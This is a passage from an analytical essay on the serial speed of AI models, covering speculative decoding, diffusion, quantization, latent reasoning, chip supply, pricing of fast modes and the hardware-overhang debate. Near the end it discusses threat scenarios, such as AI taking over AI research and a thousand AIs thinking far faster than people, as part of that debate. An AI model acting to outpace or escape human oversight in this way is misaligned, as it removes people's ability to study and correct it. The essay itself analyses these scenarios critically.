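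A hundredfold gain from this method alone would require a draft model that is right at least 99 per cent of the time and takes almost no time to run. Better draft models can only partly help, because some text is unpredictable even to the large model. *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (2025) proves an upper limit on the speed-up for a broad class of these methods. The limit depends on how many guesses the machine can check at once and how uncertain the large model is about its next token. Well-tuned existing systems already come fairly close to it.

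### Better drafts

Many draft models write one token at a time, so a longer draft takes longer. *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) avoids this by filling in a whole block of up to 16 tokens in one pass. Its draft model has only five layers, but it receives intermediate results from the large model, which contain hints about the words to come. On one Blackwell GPU, an 8-billion-weight model went from 230 to 1,175 tokens per second on maths problems, or 5.1 times as fast. That is 140 times Steinhardt's human rate, though again with a small model.

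The factor of 5.1 is partly due to a slow starting point. Taneja and colleagues got about 370 tokens per second from a different model of the same size on an older GPU, without any guessing. Measured from there, the gain would be closer to threefold. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, also found a gain of about threefold when they trained DFlash and its rivals on the same data and ran them in the same software. On a set of school maths problems, the gap between the best and worst of four methods was 4.6 times normal speed in the original publications, but only 1.5 times normal speed under equal conditions.

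Speculative decoding works best when the text is predictable. Zhou and colleagues found that DFlash-type drafts yielded 5.7 tokens per pass on the more predictable half of their ten tests and 3.3 on the other half. So far, the gain has persisted when a model has to think hard. Chen and colleagues measured speed-ups of 3.7 to 4.6 times when the 8-billion-weight model reasoned at length, including on difficult science questions. But when a larger, 27-billion-weight model summarised government reports, the yield fell from 4.5 tokens per pass with 1,000 tokens of context to 2.1 with 32,000. Some extra training of the draft model on long texts raised the yield at 32,000 tokens to 3.6.

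The gain also shrinks as more people share a machine, because the arithmetic units are then no longer idle and every rejected guess takes time from another user. DFlash's speed-up fell from 5.1 times to 2.8 times with 32 simultaneous requests. With 64, Zhou and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.4 to 1.5 times for short drafts and practically no gain for long ones. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several methods in widely used serving software and found that checking the guesses takes up most of the time and that real gains are well below the theoretical maximum.

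DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has reduced the waste. A draft model that fills in all positions at once can mix up two good phrases, such as "of course" and "no problem", and propose "of problem". *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek added a small component that adjusts each guess to fit the one before it. Another component estimates how likely each guess is to be accepted, so the system can skip the doubtful ones when the machine is busy. With real users, each chain of thought ran 60 to 85 per cent faster than before on the smaller of two models, and the machine's total output did not fall.

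DeepSeek's old system already guessed one token ahead, so this gain came on top of an earlier one. Zhou and colleagues list Qwen, Tencent, Xiaomi and Nvidia among the other developers that provide draft components for their models. Today's commercial speeds therefore include part of the gain from speculative decoding, and a forecast that multiplies them by the full factor would count that part twice.

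### Predicting several tokens without a separate model

Developers can also use multi-token prediction, which gives the large model itself extra output units, or heads, that predict the second, third and later tokens. In most systems, the large model still checks these predictions in its next pass, so the arithmetic is the same as for any other draft.

The results vary widely. In *CLP*, Xie and Zhou (2026) made a 7-billion-weight model 1.14 to 1.20 times as fast with no measurable loss of quality, and found that the extra heads' accuracy limited the gain. In *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues at Tencent (2026) trained the heads to imitate the main model's predictions and then added more heads. They report a speed-up of 220 per cent over a version with a single extra head.

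Another approach omits the check, so there is no guarantee that the text is as good as before. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to write several tokens per pass, using an ordinary model as a teacher that scores how well the tokens fit together.

Making the check more lenient lets the model accept more tokens per pass, but it can also make answers longer and less accurate. In *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested five lenient rules in 360 combinations of model, task and rule. At their most lenient settings, the rules accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per pass on average, but the answers became 1.54 times as long, so the models needed 10 per cent more passes on average than with the exact check, although the typical combination needed 7 per cent fewer. Accuracy fell in 198 of the 300 combinations that had a clear right answer.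 In one of the worst cases, a lenient rule cut the passes on a programming test by more than half, which would have shown up as a large speed-up in tokens per second, but the share of correct programs fell from 58 to 2 per cent.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks and fills in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. It then revises or completes them over several rounds. If it finishes a block of 32 tokens in eight rounds, it has used a quarter of a pass per token. Fewer rounds make the model faster, but its guesses fit together less well.

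Nvidia's *Nemotron-Labs-TwoTower* (2026) measured this trade-off by converting an ordinary 30-billion-weight model into a diffusion model. The new version generated text 2.42 times as fast and kept 98.7 per cent of the original's overall score. It lost more quality at more than three times the original speed.

Some developers claim much higher speeds, including more than 1,000 tokens per second for programming models. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the developers reported these figures themselves, using different hardware, batch sizes and baselines. It also notes that a diffusion model needs several rounds to produce any readable text, so its first words can arrive later than an ordinary model's.

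*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) is more optimistic, and asks whether diffusion could eventually make models more intelligent as well as faster. One reason it gives is that a diffusion model can improve a text by spending more rounds on it. However, the extra rounds use up the time that parallel writing saves. For now, Chen and colleagues consider open diffusion models generally weaker than ordinary ones. They had a small diffusion model write drafts and an ordinary model check them, which combines the diffusion model's speed with the ordinary model's quality.

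### Lighter passes

Storing a model's weights in fewer bits reduces the time it takes to read them. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements of Llama 3 8B on an H100, where the model ran at 136 tokens per second with 16-bit weights, 159 with 8-bit and 212 with 4-bit. Going from 16 bits to 4 made the model only 1.56 times as fast, presumably because much of each pass was spent on work other than reading weights.

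This matters even more on machines with several new GPUs. At 4 bits per weight, the open model GLM-5 needs to read 21 gigabytes per token, and SemiAnalysis calculated that eight Blackwell GPUs could read that much about 3,047 times per second. In practice, GPUs fall far short of 3,000 tokens per second for one user without speculative decoding, because fixed delays take up most of the time. Using fewer than 4 bits per weight would not reduce those delays.

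Models usually lose little quality at 4 bits. Rakka and colleagues report that careful methods keep more than 99 per cent of the accuracy on common tests. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, converted most of the weights in a trillion-weight model from 8 bits to 4. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5 Pro FP4 DFlash*, the model's score on a broad exam fell from 48 to 47 per cent. Its score fell from 78.9 to 77.4 on one programming test and rose from 57.2 to 58.8 on another. Coarser weights can hardly have improved the model's programming, so differences of this size may be mostly chance.

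A sparse model goes further and skips most of its weights for each token. Xiaomi's model, a mixture of experts, uses 42 billion of its 1.02 trillion weights per token, about 4 per cent. Most leading open models are now built this way, so today's speeds already include most of the gain.

Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. By Erdil's square-root rule, a model with a tenth of the weights runs about three times as fast if each model is spread over its best number of chips. This speed-up counts towards the forecast only if the small model keeps the large one's ability, and it rarely keeps all of it.

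### Thinking in fewer words, or in none

A reasoning model also finishes sooner, at the same serial speed, if it needs fewer tokens to reach the same conclusion. OpenAI reported a 22 per cent reduction in tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and there may be much more to gain, since models often keep writing after they have found the answer.

The more radical idea is latent reasoning, in which the model writes words only for its final answer. An ordinary model turns the result of each pass into a token and reads that token back in, which discards most of what it has just calculated. A latent reasoning model instead feeds the whole list of numbers from each pass into the next. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), existing methods typically use only about ten such internal steps, while written reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

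If ten steps could replace 10,000 tokens, the gain would be a thousandfold, but the measured gains are far smaller. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) timed several methods on one GPU, with one question at a time. The best method answered 3.9 times as fast as a model that wrote out its reasoning, and kept 97 per cent of that model's accuracy. An older method was equally fast but kept 91 per cent. The models had at most a few billion weights, and the questions were mainly school maths, which takes only a few written lines to solve. When the reasoning is that short, the possible gain is limited because the model still has to read the question and produce the answer.

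The methods are still improving quickly. *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to vary the length of its internal reasoning, rewarding correct answers and penalising extra steps. The method was 9.5 per cent more accurate than strong earlier methods of the same kind and used 27.2 per cent fewer reasoning steps. Nobody has yet shown that a few internal steps can replace a long written argument in which the model tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. Long reasoning may need many steps in a row, whether or not they are in words.

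### Do the gains multiply?

Suppose three methods make a model 3, 2 and 4 times as fast when tested separately. Together, they usually give less than a 24-fold speed-up (3 × 2 × 4), because they all save time on reading weights, and there is only so much of that time to save.

Suppose a pass takes 20 milliseconds, of which the chip spends 18 reading weights and 2 on fixed delays. The first method, speculative decoding, adds 2 milliseconds of drafting per pass and yields 3.3 tokens, so each token takes 22/3.3 = 6.7 milliseconds, a third of the original time. The second, lower precision, cuts the reading to 8 milliseconds and the pass to 10. The third, a sparse design, cuts the reading to 3 milliseconds and the pass to 5.

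| Methods in use | Reading weights | Fixed delays | Drafting | Tokens per pass | Time per token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 ms | 2 ms | none | 1 | 20 ms | |
| Speculative decoding | 18 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms | 3.3 | 6.7 ms | 3 times |
| Lower precision | 8 ms | 2 ms | none | 1 | 10 ms | 2 times |
| Sparse design | 3 ms | 2 ms | none | 1 | 5 ms | 4 times |
| All three | 1.3 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms | 3.3 | 1.6 ms | 12 times |

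Lower precision and the sparse design together cut the time spent reading weights to 18/(2.25 × 6) = 1.3 milliseconds. The delays and the drafting take as long as before, so they now make up three quarters of the total time. The combined gain is therefore about 12 times, half of what multiplying the separate gains suggests. The gain would be smaller still in practice, because each guessed token may need different experts in a sparse model. If the chip has to read twice as many weights to check a draft, the gain falls to about 10 times.

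Speed-ups come closer to multiplying when the methods act on different parts of the waiting time. Halving the number of tokens in an answer should halve the time, whatever the speed per token. But the gains still overlap somewhat. A model that learns to be terse presumably cuts padding first, and padding is what a draft model guesses best. The remaining tokens would be harder to predict, so speculative decoding would gain less from them.

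Xiaomi has tried such a combination on a large model. Its *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) describes a service that ran its trillion-weight model at more than 1,000 tokens per second on eight ordinary GPUs. The service was open to approved users for two weeks in June. Xiaomi used 4-bit weights for the experts and DFlash for the drafts, and combined the whole pass into a single program that runs continuously. Xiaomi says the model ran about ten times as fast as its standard service.

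At that speed, the model writes 120 times as fast as a person thinks, by Steinhardt's measure. It is not one of the leading models, but it is much closer to them than the 8-billion-weight models in most of these experiments.

The speed depends on the task, though. Xiaomi reports 6.3 tokens per pass for web programming, so at 1,000 tokens per second the model makes about 160 passes per second, or one every 6 milliseconds. In open-ended conversation, each pass yields only 3.2 tokens. If the passes take equally long, the model writes about 500 tokens per second, or 60 times the human rate. In both cases, most of the speed comes from the drafts.

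### From 1,500 milliseconds to 10

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the essayist Gwern argues that today's speeds are far below the limit. He starts from a programming task that a Llama model with 70 billion weights finished in 1,500 milliseconds on Cerebras hardware, at 1,500 tokens per second. He lists ten ways to make this faster and writes that he "wouldn't be surprised" if together they cut the time to about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold speed-up. He doesn't estimate the speed-up from each one separately.

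| Gwern's step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A programming language designed so that models need few tokens | Conjecture |
| Stopping early on easy steps, or running several short chains of thought at once and keeping the best | Possible today, but the gain in speed is uncertain |
| Terser reasoning | Shown, with modest savings |
| Reasoning in internal vectors, compressed into a few passes | Shown for small models and easy problems (3.9 times) |
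| Lower precision, pruning, distillation and fewer or merged layers | Lower precision shown (1.6 times from 16 to 4 bits); merging many layers without loss is conjecture |
| Higher clock speeds with stronger cooling | Partly shown, since Cerebras has doubled its clock rate |
| More specialised chips | Shown |
| Weights built into the chip | Shown for one small model at very low precision |
| A network trained into one tangle of logic gates without layers | Conjecture |
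| Entirely different hardware, such as chips that calculate with light | Conjecture |

Later hardware lets us check part of this. At 1,500 tokens per second, the task can have taken at most 2,250 tokens. Taalas's hardwired chip needs 1.8 microseconds per layer, so an 80-layer model at the same pace would take about 0.15 milliseconds per token and finish the task in a third of a second. That is 4.5 times as fast as Cerebras, before counting any delay between chips. The remaining factor of 33 would have to come from the other steps. If latent reasoning worked as well here as on school maths, and the task consisted almost entirely of reasoning, it would supply a factor of 3.9 and leave a factor of more than 8 still to be found.

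Several of the steps also overlap. A more concise model, a compact programming language and internal reasoning all remove tokens, and a token can be removed only once. Lower precision saves time on reading weights, but not on a chip with the weights built in, which doesn't need to read them.

The larger problem is that shrinking a model makes its output worse. Gwern imagines a model that its developers have halved a dozen times. If he means the number of weights, 70 billion would shrink to 17 million. The smallest model Steinhardt timed was four times that size and could hardly write a sensible paragraph. Gwern suggests running ten such models side by side and picking the best result. He thinks this could match a model ten times as large, which would make up for only three or four of the twelve halvings.

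His argument is better read as a claim about what physics allows than as a forecast. He makes it conditional on enough money, optimisation and hardware, gives no date, and doubts that anyone would need complicated programs in milliseconds. On those terms it is plausible, but it offers little support for a hundredfold gain within a few years on a model that must stay as capable as a person.

### Less computing for the same ability

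Another argument for fast progress is that developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing. If they continue, human-level AI should soon need only a small fraction of the computing it needed at first, but it would not necessarily run faster by the same factor.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson and his colleagues (2025) measured the savings from software improvements as compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same result without an improvement. They trained a small model with and without several well-known improvements, and found that three that work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. From the literature, they estimated that the transformer design cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 in large models, but by little in small ones. Josephson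 also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that AI companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes of 2 times and occasionally of 10.

These factors are about training, and a model that needed less training isn't necessarily faster to run. If a developer gets the same model from half as much training, it still has the same layers and weights, so each pass takes just as long. Conversely, multi-query attention saved almost nothing in Josephson's training comparison, but it makes long texts faster to generate by shrinking the KV cache.

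Some of the savings lead to smaller models, which are faster, but the speed-up is much smaller than the saving in compute. A common rule of thumb for training is to increase the number of weights and the amount of text by the same factor. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so a developer who needs a hundredth of the compute can use a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the text. By Erdil's square-root rule, this would make the model only about three times as fast on the same kind of chip. Developers who cared mainly about speed could do better by training an even smaller model on more text, though this would take more training compute.

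So far, AI developers have mostly used efficiency gains to make models smarter rather than faster. Amodei observed that more intelligent systems are so valuable that companies put all the savings into training smarter models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on somewhat better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek used the saving to compete with the best models of the time instead of building a much smaller one.

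Developers use gains in serial speed in a similar way, to give the user a better answer after the same wait. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* predicts that faster generation will allow longer chains of reasoning, or more attempts at the same problem, within the time a user is willing to wait. Xiaomi advertises its fast service partly by saying that the model can follow dozens of lines of reasoning in the time it used to need for one.

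## How many fast copies could be run, how soon and at what price?

Xiaomi ran its fast service on eight ordinary GPUs, so any company that already owns such machines could offer something similar once it had the software. A company with a million GPUs could run 125,000 copies of a trillion-weight model at up to 1,000 tokens per second, even if each machine served only one user. Software speed-ups can spread quickly because they use this overhang of existing hardware, while speed-ups that depend on special chips take longer because the chips still have to be made.

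### Waiting for chips

Google needed 15 months to design, build and deploy its first TPU. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, and the investment firm Activant Capital expected Nvidia's racks of Groq chips to go on general sale in the second half of 2026, about a year later at most. But Groq had presumably done much of the design work before the deal. Taalas says it can put a new model into its existing chip design in about two months. But the factory can't start until the developer has finished the model, so chips hardwired for a new model can't be stockpiled in advance.

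Makers then have to produce the chips in quantity. OpenAI opened its Cerebras service in August, but its sign-up page, *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, says that capacity is limited and that the company will choose customers partly by how well their work suits the service. According to Activant Capital, OpenAI has paid for Cerebras's wafer output through 2028, so its rivals may have to wait longer.

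Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) estimated how fast the production of AI chips could grow. It supplements AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Dean expected two bottlenecks until the end of that year, HBM and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Manufacturers were planning to expand both by about 1.6 times a year. He thought they would double their production lines instead, but lose part of the gain because the newer products are harder to make, leaving growth of 1.65 times a year.

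The factories that print the chips had more room to make AI chips. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3 per cent of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. Dean expected their share to stay below about 40 per cent until 2027, after which a shortage of factory space would slow growth to about 1.25 times a year. He estimated that all AI data centres would need 29 gigawatts of power in 2026 and 62 in 2027. About 50 of those 62 would be in the United States, around 3.5 per cent of the country's generating capacity.

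A chip that keeps its weights in SRAM avoids the delay of reading them from HBM, but it needs far more silicon per weight. Dean's forecast for 2026 was enough silicon for 16 million chips the size of an H100. A Cerebras wafer has the area of more than fifty H100s, so that silicon would make about 300,000 wafers. A model with a trillion weights needs 23 wafers, so the wafers would form about 13,000 machines, with no silicon left for GPUs. Each machine could serve at least 23 users at a time, one per wafer, or about 300,000 users in total.

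Dean put the full cost of owning one wafer at $2 million to $3 million, so 23 wafers would cost $46 million to $69 million. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* argues that the price is not justified once a model or its KV cache is too big for the wafer's memory. It also attributes the high cost to defects, but Xie and colleagues found that nearly every wafer is usable, so limited memory explains it better.

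### Copies on the machines that trained the model

A company that has just finished training a model has a large number of suitable chips with nothing to do. Steinhardt worked out how much thinking they could produce. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and one forward pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same arithmetic would pay for about 900 billion forward passes. At his human rate of 500 tokens per minute, that is about 3,400 years of thought. (These are years without sleep. A person who does 30 hours of intensive work a week would need about 19,000.)

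The number of weights cancels out of this calculation because training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, whatever the size of the model. Generating a token takes one forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A developer who trains on more text ends up with hardware that can generate more tokens with the finished model.

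For 2030, Steinhardt forecast a training run of 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times as many as for GPT-3. If developers increase weights and text by the same factor, the amount of text grows by the square root of 33,000, or about 180-fold. He multiplied this by four because GPT-3 had about four times as many weights as was ideal for its training budget. The result is 2.5 million years of thought. He then lowered the estimate to 1.8 million, with a range from 0.4 to 10 million, because developers might run short of good text. His factors multiply to about 1.4 million after this correction, but the difference is small compared with the range.

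A second estimate is based on usage rather than training. If a million people use a model at the same time, its owner must already have the hardware to run a million copies.

At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. Steinhardt also applied his *k*² trade, which cuts total output by four fifths to make each copy 25 times as fast. The same amount of computing then produces only 360,000 years of work, but 360,000 copies running at 125 times human speed would finish it in about three days.

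Both examples use as much computing as the whole training run, but in much less time. Steinhardt assumed that training would take up to 1.2 years. Doing the same arithmetic in 2.4 months requires six times as many chips, and doing it in three days requires 150 times as many. The table also shows what the training machines could do by themselves.

| Copies running at once | Speed of each | Time | Work done | Hardware needed |
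|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 5 times human | 1.2 years | 1.8 million years | The training machines |
| 1.8 million | 5 times human | 2.4 months | 1.8 million years | 6 times as much |
| 360,000 | 125 times human | 3 days | 360,000 years | 150 times as much |
| 2,400 | 125 times human | 1.2 years | 360,000 years | The training machines |

Steinhardt thought that a company with strong reasons could get about ten times the hardware it had trained on. That would be enough for the second row but far too little for the third. On the training machines alone, the company could run either 300,000 copies at 5 times human speed or 2,400 copies at 125 times. Even the smaller group would do as much thinking as 300,000 people who never slept. On real chips that group would probably be smaller still, because delays between chips make the trade worse than *k*².

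### The compute forecast of AI 2027

Dean measured computing power in H100-equivalents, each able to do as much arithmetic as one H100 GPU. He expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, with the leading AI company holding 15 to 20 per cent. The company would use only 6 per cent of its share to run AI researchers, because running more would leave too little computing power for their experiments.

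That 6 per cent would still run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, about 50 times Steinhardt's human rate. (The number of copies comes from Dean's detailed table; his summary gives a million.) Much of the speed comes from smaller models. In Dean's forecast, better algorithms shrink the AI researchers from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027, while their ability keeps rising.

The forecast also relies on a chip that did not exist when he wrote it. He assumed AI would help the company design its own inference chip, with 60 times the silicon of an H100, 17.8 terabytes of HBM and a memory bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second. Each chip would cost $600,000, and the company would have the equivalent of 10,000 of them for its AI researchers by the end of 2027.

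Dean showed what 1,000 of these chips could do with a model of 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. If every chip holds the whole model, each has room left for the KV caches of 440 users. Each pass then reads 16 terabytes, so each user gets 45 tokens per second, and the 1,000 chips run 440,000 chains of thought. Alternatively, ten chips can share one copy of the model and serve ten users. A pass then reads 5.3 terabytes at ten times the bandwidth. Each user gets 1,350 tokens per second, about 160 times Steinhardt's human rate, but the 1,000 chips run only 1,000 chains.

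In this example, a 30-fold gain in speed cuts total output by a factor of 15. Steinhardt's rule would give a factor of only 5.5, so Dean's estimate is more cautious, but it is still too optimistic about the fast version. He assumed that the ten chips could exchange results without delay, and thought such delays were unlikely to change his results much. His model has 250 layers. With two exchanges per layer, at the 4.5 microseconds that Taneja and colleagues measured on eight GPUs, the exchanges would take 2.25 milliseconds per token, three times as long as reading the memory. The speed would fall from 1,350 tokens per second to about 330.

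The speeds Dean forecast have nevertheless arrived early. In August 2026, OpenAI was advertising up to 750 tokens per second on wafers that Cerebras designed without waiting for an AI research boom. OpenAI's GPU version of GPT-6 Astra reaches perhaps 390 tokens per second, which is more than Dean expected before the last quarter of 2027. However, these models may have far fewer than 10 trillion weights, and OpenAI has not published their sizes.

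Dean's forecast for the wafer was too low on speed and too high on memory. He expected the 2027 version to read 34,000 terabytes per second and hold 72 gigabytes. The wafers in Cerebras's CS-4 already read about 42,000 terabytes per second, but they still hold 44 gigabytes. More bandwidth makes each copy faster, while more memory lets an owner run larger models or more copies on the same number of wafers. Dean's figure of several hundred thousand fast copies is for 2027, so it is too early to say that he was wrong, but a service that has to select its customers is probably running far fewer copies than that.

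### What developers charge for speed

Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 on 7 February 2026. Willison (2026), in *7th February 2026*, reported that it cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, instead of the usual $5 and $25. Customers paid six times as much per token for 2.5 times the speed, though Activant Capital later put the gain in speed closer to 1.75 times.

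Over the next nine months, the price of fast output from an Opus model fell by 73 per cent. By June, Anthropic was charging $50 per million output tokens for the fast version of Opus 4.8. In November it charged $40 for Opus 5.5, which is presumably a better model, still with a promised speed-up of up to 2.5 times. According to Anthropic's documentation, fast mode speeds up the writing but doesn't shorten the wait for the first token.

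OpenAI sells several speeds of the same model. At the standard speed, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to CloudZero, which helps firms track computing costs. Customers who can wait pay half as much, and Fast mode users pay double. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI*, notes that OpenAI first labelled Fast mode in its programming tool as 1.5 times the normal speed, then corrected this to 2 times. Ultrafast costs business customers who pay with credits six times the standard rate.

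| Version | Price per token, against standard | Speed, against standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast (February) | 6 times | 2.5 times, later about 1.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast (June) | 2 times, if the standard price was still $25 | Up to 2.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 2 times | 2 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 6 times | Up to 8 times |
| Steinhardt's rule with *k* = 5 | 5 times | 25 times |

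Buyers now pay roughly in proportion to the speed they get. If Steinhardt's rule held for real machines and suppliers passed on only their costs, an eightfold speed-up would raise the price by a factor of 2.8. OpenAI charges more than twice that. The difference may come partly from profit and partly from delays between chips, which the rule leaves out.

The advertised speeds are also maximums. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises up to 2.5 times the normal speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the guarantee for large customers is only 80 tokens per second for a typical request. That is about 1.5 times the standard service's speed of about 54 tokens per second.

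These prices make very fast thought look affordable. At Steinhardt's rate, a person thinks 30,000 tokens in an hour. GPT-6 Astra writes that many for $1.50 at standard speed, $3 in Fast mode and, if the sixfold rate applies to dollar prices too, $9 in Ultrafast. In an hour, Ultrafast could write about 1.4 million tokens, equivalent to 47 hours of human thought, for about $420. If the price rose in proportion to speed beyond Ultrafast, 830 tokens per second would cost about 13 times the standard price, or $19 for the equivalent of an hour of human thought. The true figures are higher, because models use more words than people do and customers also pay for every token the model reads. But even several times $19 would be cheap for an hour of a good engineer's thinking.

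Prices can also understate costs, because suppliers use them to attract customers. OpenAI now offers Ultrafast versions of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. Until the end of 2026, many of its business customers pay nothing extra for Fast mode. It is hard to tell from such offers what a fast token costs to produce, or what it would cost if all customers wanted fast tokens.

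Xie and colleagues expect chips that hold a model's weights in SRAM to let suppliers serve more people at today's premium speeds and also sell speeds that GPUs can't reach. The extra capacity would lower the price of existing fast services, while suppliers would charge more for the new speeds.

### Is overhang a reason to keep going?

Some people who worry about AI have concluded from the idea of overhang that developers should not slow down. If the best AI always needs most of the world's computers, nobody can suddenly run thousands of copies of it, and each improvement has to wait for more hardware. But a five-year ban on progress would let hardware pile up, and AI abilities might jump when the ban ended. Safety researchers would have had little time to study the new systems, and the public little time to get used to them.

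If the stock of AI computing kept growing at Dean's rate of 2.25 times a year, it would be 58 times as large after five years. Manufacturers would also have had time to produce programmable fast chips in large numbers, so the first system after the ban might run faster as well as in more copies.

On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument in a page titled *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* They doubt that steady growth in computing would keep progress gradual, because intelligence may have thresholds. The step from chimpanzees to humans was smooth but still too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might be just clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and soon afterwards there could be a thousand AIs, each thinking thousands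 of times faster than people. They argue that AI could become much more efficient, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses only as much power as a large light bulb.

That comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because a data centre runs a very large number of copies at once. The chips in their story would also take time to make. Google's 15 months was for a chip that humans designed. An AI might shorten the design stage, but factories would still have to make the chips. Better algorithms don't have to be manufactured, so the half of the threshold argument that relies on them is much stronger.

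Their next objection is harder to answer. They point out that the hardware used to train a model can run copies of it afterwards, as in Steinhardt's calculation. Racing ahead doesn't prevent this kind of overhang, because every large training run creates one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even gradual progress would not solve the problem they care about most, which is that nobody knows how to make AI reliably want what its developers intend. They think this research needs many steps in sequence, so training more systems sooner doesn't help. They also say that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify OpenAI's pace, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This is good evidence that he didn't take the argument very seriously, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

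For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a post for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger went through several hundred graphs of technological progress. He looked for cases where something external interrupted a steady trend and rapid catch-up followed. His short answer to the title's question was no.

The closest case was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work, and then made little progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. The capacity of optical cables did pause and catch up, but it paused for a technical reason, since the next generation needed three changes to work together. Alcohol was banned in the United States from 1920 to 1933, and people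 drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

Heninger gave reasons why overhangs might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. When biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, they replaced it with strict guidelines. Investors and talented people leave a field that may never reopen. Since AI is one of the main markets for GPUs, a ban would probably slow their improvement too. He still thought an overhang was plausible, but not the most likely result of a pause.

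One commenter on the post objected that other technologies are limited mainly by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger's point about the GPU market only partly answers this objection. In Dean's forecast for 2026, the leading company uses 40 per cent of its computing for training runs and 28 per cent to serve customers. A ban on training new models would therefore remove much of the demand for chips, but developers would still want better ones to run their existing models. The historical search is also inconclusive here, because very few of the cases had an outside interruption that later ended completely.

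Steven Byrnes (2023) raised a different objection to the argument in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He gave a 75 per cent probability that, after people had spent a few years improving the software, a single gaming PC of January 2023 could run, at human speed, an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. If so, there is no point in hurrying to prevent an overhang, because the hardware is already in people's homes. About 130,000 of the graphics cards he meant had been sold by January 2023, mostly to individuals.

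Byrnes estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses every second. He allowed one operation per signal and concluded that 10¹⁴ operations per second would be more than enough. He expected the real requirement to be much lower, because a program can carry out the brain's method directly instead of imitating each neuron. Similarly, a laptop multiplies two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He also estimated that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information, which is less than many language models need for their weights.

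Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for a human-level system, 3,000 times Byrnes's estimate. With Dean's 100 million H100-equivalents, the world could run about 330,000 such systems at the Metaculus figure, or a billion at Byrnes's. A few years of extra chip production would make a large difference to how many copies could start at once if the Metaculus figure is right, but at Byrnes's figure the number is enormous with or without a pause.

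Byrnes considered the objection that the first human-level AI might be so inefficient that it barely fits on the largest computers. He replied that far more people experiment on small machines, so a start-up or a university group might find the decisive algorithm first. The leading models of 2026 have come from companies with huge data centres, which counts against his argument so far. But he was thinking of a method that nobody has found yet, and his estimate is of little use for judging how much hardware a language model would need to reach human level.

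## Would faster text generation make work go faster?

In Cerebras's tests, the advertised 14-fold speed-up of GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 5.6-fold on professional assignments, which include steps that a faster chip doesn't speed up. Amdahl's law applies to whole tasks as it does to energy. If a model's thinking takes up a share *p* of a task's time and becomes *s* times as fast, the task becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

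If a model spends 90 minutes of a 100-minute task generating text, making generation a hundred times faster cuts those 90 minutes to 0.9. The other steps still take 10 minutes, so the whole task takes 10.9 minutes, which is about nine times as fast.

| Share of the time spent thinking | Model 14 times as fast | Model 100 times as fast | Model infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2 times | 2 times |
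| 90% | 6 times | 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 12 times | 50 times | 100 times |

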